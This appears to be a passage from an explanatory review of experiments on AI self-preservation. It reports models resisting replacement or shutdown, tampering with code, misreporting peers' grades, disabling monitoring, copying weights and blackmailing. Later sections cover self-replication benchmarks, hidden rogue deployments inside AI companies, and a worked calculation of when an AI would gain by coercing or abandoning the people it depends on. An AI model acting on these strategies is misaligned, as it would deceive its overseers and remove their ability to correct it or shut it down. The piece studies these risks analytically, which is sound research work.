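According to Chin, Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in a follow-up study in May 2026 by training Claude on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. More recent Claude models score at or close to zero on the original test. If the stories helped to cause the drop, imitation probably contributed to the blackmail. But because the training combined stories with principles, we can't tell from the drop how much each contributed to it.

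Chin thinks the underlying motive remains and will show up in other forms, and mentions other misconduct that Anthropic found in high-risk tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. These findings are a good reason not to treat a low blackmail rate as proof of general good behaviour. But helping with fraud doesn't keep a model running, so it is poor evidence of a lasting motive to survive.

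Chin describes tests of OpenAI's o1 model that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, carried out and published in December 2024 alongside the model's system card, the developer's report on tests of a new model. The researchers gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 per cent of tests, and tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring system in less than 1 per cent of tests. Apollo presented these as tests of whether o1 could recognise and use such strategies, not of how often it would do so in normal use.

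### Judging one's own replacement

In all of these experiments, a model could protect itself only by breaking a rule or harming somebody. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026), 23 models could protect themselves more easily, by recommending against an upgrade. Each of the 1,000 scenarios gives benchmark scores for an AI system in use and for a proposed replacement, which scores up to 5 percentage points higher on average. The model judges every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement.

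A model's *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system and installing the new one when it plays the new one. A model that judged only by the scores would make the same recommendation in both roles, so its rate would be near zero. Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5 per cent, and a fast version of Grok 4 had the highest, at 77.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 per cent, but the newer GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent. Biased models playing the old system often cited switching costs and risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when playing the new one.

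A system that cares about the company's results has more reason to step aside when its replacement is better. Self-preservation rates fell as the performance gap grew, and Migliarini and colleagues found the strongest bias at gaps below 2 points. But either answer is also easiest to defend when the gap is small, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models were weighing their stake.

The researchers also added single statements to the prompt for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. The table gives both versions' self-preservation rates.

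| Statement added | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also answer, for comparison | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility before your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The baseline for the version that reasons first varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the smaller differences in that column may be noise. Both versions resisted less when the new model was a descendant of the old one, as one would expect of an agent whose successor probably shares its goal. The result also fits Hao and Ho's finding that a model's stated attitude to deletion depends on what it identifies with.

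The version that answers directly still had a rate of 32.1 per cent when it was explicitly told to accept replacement. Unclear instructions are unlikely to explain this, although a fairly small model may just be bad at following instructions.

Longer reasoning generally lowered the rate. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 per cent at the highest. One might expect the opposite if models resisted because they had worked out that survival would serve their goals. However, Migliarini and colleagues found that some models recognised the test when they reasoned at length, so they may have been giving the answer the testers seemed to want.

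A model that argued for whichever side it was on would have a self-preservation rate of 100 per cent, even if it didn't care about survival. To check for this, the researchers also asked the models to compare the two systems as an outside judge. The models' recommendations as the replacement generally agreed with their recommendations as the judge, but in the models with the highest rates, their recommendations as the old system often didn't. This suggests that most of the inconsistency comes from reluctance to be replaced. But when the gap between the two systems was small, gpt-oss-20b mostly sided with the old system as a judge, and its recommendations as the replacement departed from that neutral view.

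The bias persisted even when keeping the old system was dangerous. In a further test, the old system was more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code than the new one, which was equally capable. Self-preservation rates rose in three of the six models tested and fell in the other three, but all six had rates of at least 30 per cent.

In a final test that used real benchmark results, models answered under their own names. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although both had stronger results than its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger at least half the time, including some with lower scores than its own. Its very low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect a habit of deferring rather than better judgment.

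### Giving up a task to stay alive

If a model protects itself only so that it can complete its task, it should let itself die when that is the best way to complete the task. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested something close to this in a simple simulated world based on Sugarscape, an older simulation of creatures that compete for food. Each language model controls a character on a grid. The character uses energy at every step, gains energy from food, and dies if its energy runs out.

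In the main test for this purpose, the character's instructions were to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe. In the other, the prompt included a warning that the character had to cross a poison area to reach the treasure and would die soon after stepping on the poison. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Models | Safe route | Poisoned route |
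|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |

Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six runs of each kind. If so, the drop for GPT-4o-mini is a difference of only one run.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that a survival instinct can override an assigned task, but their experiment may not show this. A character that stays out of the poison gets no treasure, so if crossing offers any chance of success, concern for the task can't explain a refusal to cross. But crossing may have offered no chance of success. Even the models that always complied advanced only 6.7 steps on average on the poisoned route, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one, so the poison may have killed their characters before they reached the treasure. A model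 that expected this had no task-related reason to enter, and even the slightest aversion to dying would have kept it out. A better test would guarantee that the character collects the treasure just before it dies.

In another experiment, two characters start next to each other with little energy and no food in sight. Each can share its energy or kill the other and take what it has. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never did. Neither character had a task, so pursuit of a task can't explain the attacks.

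The researchers then added a sentence saying that the model was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's earlier aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, not strategic game-playing. The drop seems to be at least as good evidence of role-play, because the character was in the same danger and only the description had changed. In both experiments, the model would also have kept running if its character had died.

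### Protecting other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues report that all eight models they tested acted to save other models from shutdown, even though a reason to protect oneself isn't generally a reason to protect anyone else. The tested model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. No prompt asked it to prevent the shutdown, and it learned about its past dealings with the other model from documents it came across during the task. Kahn describes an earlier version of the study, with seven models.

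In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials. Other models inflated the peer's marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical. The models also protected peers that had been uncooperative, but less often.

Pursuit of the assigned task can't explain this behaviour, since a model could save its peer only by doing the task badly or not at all. Dawn Song, who led the research, said the prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal either. Potter and colleagues mention several possible explanations: role-play, patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know which is right.

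A later replication with five of the models confirmed that they protected friendlier peers more, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators also tested four models with a human employee in place of the AI peer, who would lose their job after a low mark. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, which fits a general reluctance to harm a colleague better than a special loyalty to other AIs.

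Having a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials without a peer and 31 per cent with one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Flash were shut down. On that reasoning, survival is an instrumental goal, and a peer gives the model another reason to survive because it can be a partner only while running. But role-play could produce the same increase, because a story about two partners facing shutdown is more dramatic than a story about one program.

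### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one feature of a test and keeps the rest the same.

| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Clear order to shut down, with more and more work at risk | Same facts in a less dramatic story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the task | No resistance | Resistance once enough work is at risk | Same as before |
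| Separate survival disposition | Resistance continues | Resistance doesn't depend on the work | Same as before |
| Role-play | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Less resistance |
| Unclear instructions | No resistance | No resistance | Same as before, if the instructions are still unclear |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the comparison in the first column. Their work left open whether models resist shutdown because they value the task or because they don't know which instruction to follow. The comparison in the second column would settle this. If a model obeys a clear shutdown order whether it stands to lose two easy sums or a week of someone's research, its earlier resistance probably came from confusion about which instruction to follow. If it obeys for the sums but resists for the research, it is weighing the task against the order.

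An experimenter could also vary the protective effect, which is how much a system's actions can change its chance of survival. A model that resists because it calculates that resistance will help should stop once it learns that nothing it does can affect the shutdown, even if it has much unfinished work, while a model playing a desperate character might keep pleading. The experiments above mostly vary what the system stands to lose, so this comparison would test the other half of the theory.

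*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) tested whether a very small model would choose to stop a process or keep it running. In some scenarios the process was the model itself, and in others it was something else. Davaripour adjusted the model's internal activity to push it towards stopping, which changed its choice in only four scenarios, all involving its own shutdown. Four cases are too few to establish a difference between the two kinds of scenario, and Davaripour warns that a preference for keeping a process running doesn't demonstrate a motive.

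A model's stated reasons are not enough to show whether it values its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, it played a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model kept recommending that it remain available during the move, citing its knowledge of past problems and the risks of the transition. It did not refuse or lie, but a second model scored the conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. A system concerned only with good service might give the same reasons, and we know that this model has a survival disposition because it was trained to have one.

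These comparisons also depend on whether the model believes what the experimenter tells it. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test. Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown because it suspected the scenario was a puzzle. Suspecting a test can therefore raise or lower the measured rate, so experimenters need to find out what the model believed before they can say why it resisted.

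## What present AI systems can do to keep themselves running

In several of these tests, researchers gave each model an apparent way to save itself, such as sending a threatening email. Outside a test, the people who run a model have many ways to stop it, and a model that blocks one of them may gain only a few minutes. Whether resistance makes sense for a real system depends on how much it would protect that system. For most systems in ordinary use in 2026, resistance would probably provide almost no protection, but some of the abilities that could make it more effective are improving quickly.

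### What continued operation requires

To keep running, a language model needs a copy of its weights and enough computing power to load them. It also needs money to pay for the computing power, or credentials that give it access to other people's machines. It then has to keep the machines' owners from removing it, and over the years somebody has to replace broken parts and keep the electricity on. People provide all of this for a commercial model. A system that tried to continue against their wishes would have to get it some other way, and the attempt would fail if any one item were missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about AI catastrophes in general, that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole path.

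How much extra copies protect a system also depends on whether the threat is to one running copy or to the model as a whole. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of crashing today. The chance that they all crash is practically zero, and if the others can take over its work, no single copy has much reason to protect itself. But if the developer withdraws the model, all 1,000 copies stop together, so a 10 per cent chance of withdrawal is a 10 per cent chance of losing them all. Only a copy beyond the developer's reach would lower that risk, because another 1,000 on the same machines would stop with the rest.

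### Tests of self-replication

A model replicates itself if it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides this into component tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and had more trouble installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

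AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. AISI's blog listed no newer self-replication results as of late October 2026, so these figures describe models that are more than a year old.

Scores on separate steps can greatly overstate a system's chance of completing them all. If a system has a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, and the results are independent, it will complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it will succeed about 66 per cent of the time. Gradual progress on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete the whole task. AISI's 60 per cent is an average over different tasks, so it can't be used directly in this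 calculation. With three attempts at each step, the first system's chance rises from 13 to about 77 per cent, although each failure gives someone a chance to notice.

Test scores can be too low as well as too high. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities. Some models can also deliberately underperform when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for models that reasoned about doing this without being told to and found none, but it accepts that its monitor could have missed some.

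Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown tests with maths problems, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The researchers told an agent to break into a target machine and start a working copy of a model there, then left it to work without help. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for Opus 4, from May 2025.

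This is a large improvement, but Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the target machines were intentionally vulnerable. One critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared such test environments to "soft jelly". The agents were also following orders, so their success doesn't show whether they would replicate unasked. The experts who spoke to Live Science worried less about rogue AI than about criminals who might give such orders.

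### The missing weights

In Palisade's test, Qwen models, which are openly available, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead.

A running copy of Qwen doesn't keep Claude running. It might serve Claude's goal, but only if Qwen adopted that goal and pursued it reliably. An agent that doubts a successor chosen by its developers should have similar doubts about an unrelated model it installed itself. Qwen doesn't face this problem, but it also needs less protection because anyone can download its weights. If its developer deleted its own copy, many others would remain.

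Futurism quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warning that people will soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could steal its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's experiment didn't test whether a model can steal its weights when its developer keeps them private, but other results are relevant. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that in AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over a simulated corporate network. AISI estimated that the attacks would take human experts several working days. But a developer may guard its weights much better than the simulated company guarded its network, and the model would also have to move a very large file without anyone noticing.

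### Staying on other people's machines

A copy of an AI system on somebody else's computer lasts only until the owner removes it. In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread across poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could carry out the steps but struggled to complete the entire sequence. The openly available model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

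A model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware Anthropic tried, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Anthropic said that no fully autonomous replicator exists today, but that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It expected such models to spread slowly and to be hard to stop, because there would be no central place to switch them off.

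A slow replicator can still last if it spreads faster than people remove it. For example, if each copy makes a new one every five days on average, and owners delete a copy after ten days on average, each copy produces two others in its lifetime and the number of copies tends to grow. If owners delete a copy after only four days on average, each produces 0.8 others, and the copies eventually die out.

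Even the faster spreader could die out early. If copying and deletion happen at random at these rates, a single initial copy and all its descendants have a 50 per cent chance of dying out. Starting with five copies lowers that chance to about 3 per cent. This assumes that owners find each copy independently, but identical copies on similar devices share the same weaknesses, so one security update might remove most of them at once.

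Size creates another difficulty. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) describes sceptics' argument that AI models are too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power. Anthropic responded by studying small models, but these are generally less capable. The systems best able to plan for their own survival may therefore be the hardest to hide. A large model could release a small one, but it would then rely on a different system, as Claude would if it released Qwen.

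Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely such a spread is, but that it is neither impossible nor certain. Martin is right that running on a device is much easier than surviving on it against opposition. But the comparison of Opus 4 with Opus 4.6 is a reason not to assume the remaining steps will stay difficult for long.

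### Agents inside AI companies

An agent that works inside the company that built it may not need to steal weights or break into a data centre, because it already runs on the company's machines. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this situation at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in his account of the findings that this conclusion applied to all four companies.

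Starting a hidden deployment is easier than sustaining one. The company owns the chips and pays for the electricity, and it can stop the agents once it finds them. If it searches every day and has a 5 per cent chance of finding them each time, the deployment has about a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 days. If each search has a 20 per cent chance of finding them, that falls to about 0.1 per cent. The agents could also have a motive other than survival, such as Wiblin's example of acquiring more computing power, which could help with almost any demanding task.

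In several incidents in 2026, agents undergoing security tests broke into or attacked real outside systems, which showed that they could do more than many people had assumed. These incidents are poor evidence that the agents wanted to survive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

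In the same investigation, some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, because the results could help the others. An early agent also passed its research to a later one with the same task, and the later agent went on to organise much of the work. In a group like this, a project can outlast any of the runs that contribute to it. Each agent then has less reason to keep its own run going, but the group may have more reason to preserve its means of communication. Stopping one agent may therefore achieve very little.

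### Dependence on people

An AI system running on stolen weights and hijacked computers would still depend on human industry. Its chips would wear out, and it would need power stations, factories and people to make repairs. Even a system that copied itself onto household devices would need families to buy the devices and plug them in.

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, criticises Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model for leaving out the risk that the agent itself will break down. In the model, an agent has reason to take resources from a region it doesn't care about. Neyer argues that an agent that harms the people around it may destroy its own supply of spare parts, so looking after them could be its safest strategy. He worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where he found that it is very hard to get a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably.

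As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a system's goal benefits equally from every year the system runs at full capacity. If the system cooperates, people maintain its hardware, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that they shut it down for good. Counting the present year, it can expect 1 / 0.1 = 10 years of work. If it cripples human industry instead, nobody can shut it down, but half of its remaining hardware fails each year. It can then expect the equivalent of only 1 / 0.5 = 2 full years, so it should cooperate.

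Cooperating with people is better for the system only while the share of hardware it would lose each year without them is greater than the yearly risk that they will shut it down. If the system learns to maintain itself, it would lose less hardware without people, and cooperation could stop being the better choice.

| What the system does | Yearly risk or loss | Expected years of full work |
|---|---|---|
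| Cooperates permanently | 10% risk of shutdown | 10 |
| Turns on people now, unable to do repairs | 50% of hardware | 2 |
| Turns on people now, able to do most repairs | 5% of hardware | 20 |
| Cooperates for five years, then turns on people, able by then to do most repairs | 10% risk, then 5% of hardware | 15.9 |
| Controls enough people to keep up most repairs | 4% risk of shutdown and 5% of hardware | 11.4 |

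The fourth row is the most worrying for anyone reassured by AI systems' dependence on humans. A system that can't yet do its own repairs has a good reason to cooperate, but also a reason to use the time to become independent. Richard Ngo makes this objection in a comment on Neyer's essay. He accepts that Neyer's argument counts against suddenly killing humans, but not against gradually automating away their work. Automation tends to happen anyway, he says, and it reduces people's power over the future. People who saw only the first five years might conclude that the system was content to work with them.

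Neyer replies that people could watch for warning signs, such as a sealed data centre where machines do all the repairs and only discarded electronics are needed from outside. When he wrote, he thought this was far off. He also doubts that robots could be much cheaper than humans, who repair themselves and are made of abundant materials. But a system whose goal is independence from human control might use robots even if they cost more. In the table, the system gains from independence even though it loses 5 per cent of its hardware each year.

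An AI system may not need full independence. Ngo points out that many rulers have obtained cheap labour by enslaving people, not by treating them gently, and the last row describes a system that keeps its human workforce but limits their power to shut it down. Its expected work is slightly higher than under cooperation, even though it can't maintain itself. Neyer accepts that coercion is a risk but doubts that a system could manage it without a single global government. If several independent states remained, he expects that those outside its control would attack its hardware. If the risk of attack were 6 per cent a year instead of 4, the system's expected work would fall to about 9.3 years, less than it could expect from cooperating.

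Donald Hobson, another commenter, suggests that a system could use helpers who don't know whom they are helping. It could earn money online, pose as a company director who works remotely, and pay people to build robots. The robots could be ten times slower than human workers, as long as they were reliable and could build more of themselves. This plan would avoid open conflict while the system was weakest, but it would require skills far beyond copying a file to a vulnerable computer. Aaro Salosensaari asks in the same discussion how much computing power a system would need just to model the economy that keeps one data centre running, before adding any robots.

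A system must also understand its dependence on people for that dependence to restrain it. Salosensaari imagines a system that knows how to upload itself to data centres but not how people build and maintain them. It might fill every available machine with copies of itself, leave no spare computing power, and damage people's ability to make more. Hobson thinks a superintelligent system would obviously understand this risk, which is plausible, but a less capable one could do serious damage before it learned.

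A system with a short-term goal may understand that it depends on people and still have no reason to cooperate with them. In the example, the system does a full year's work in the first year whether or not it cooperates, so cooperation pays off only in later years. If its goal ends this year, the later decay of its hardware gives it no reason to spare the people who could repair it.
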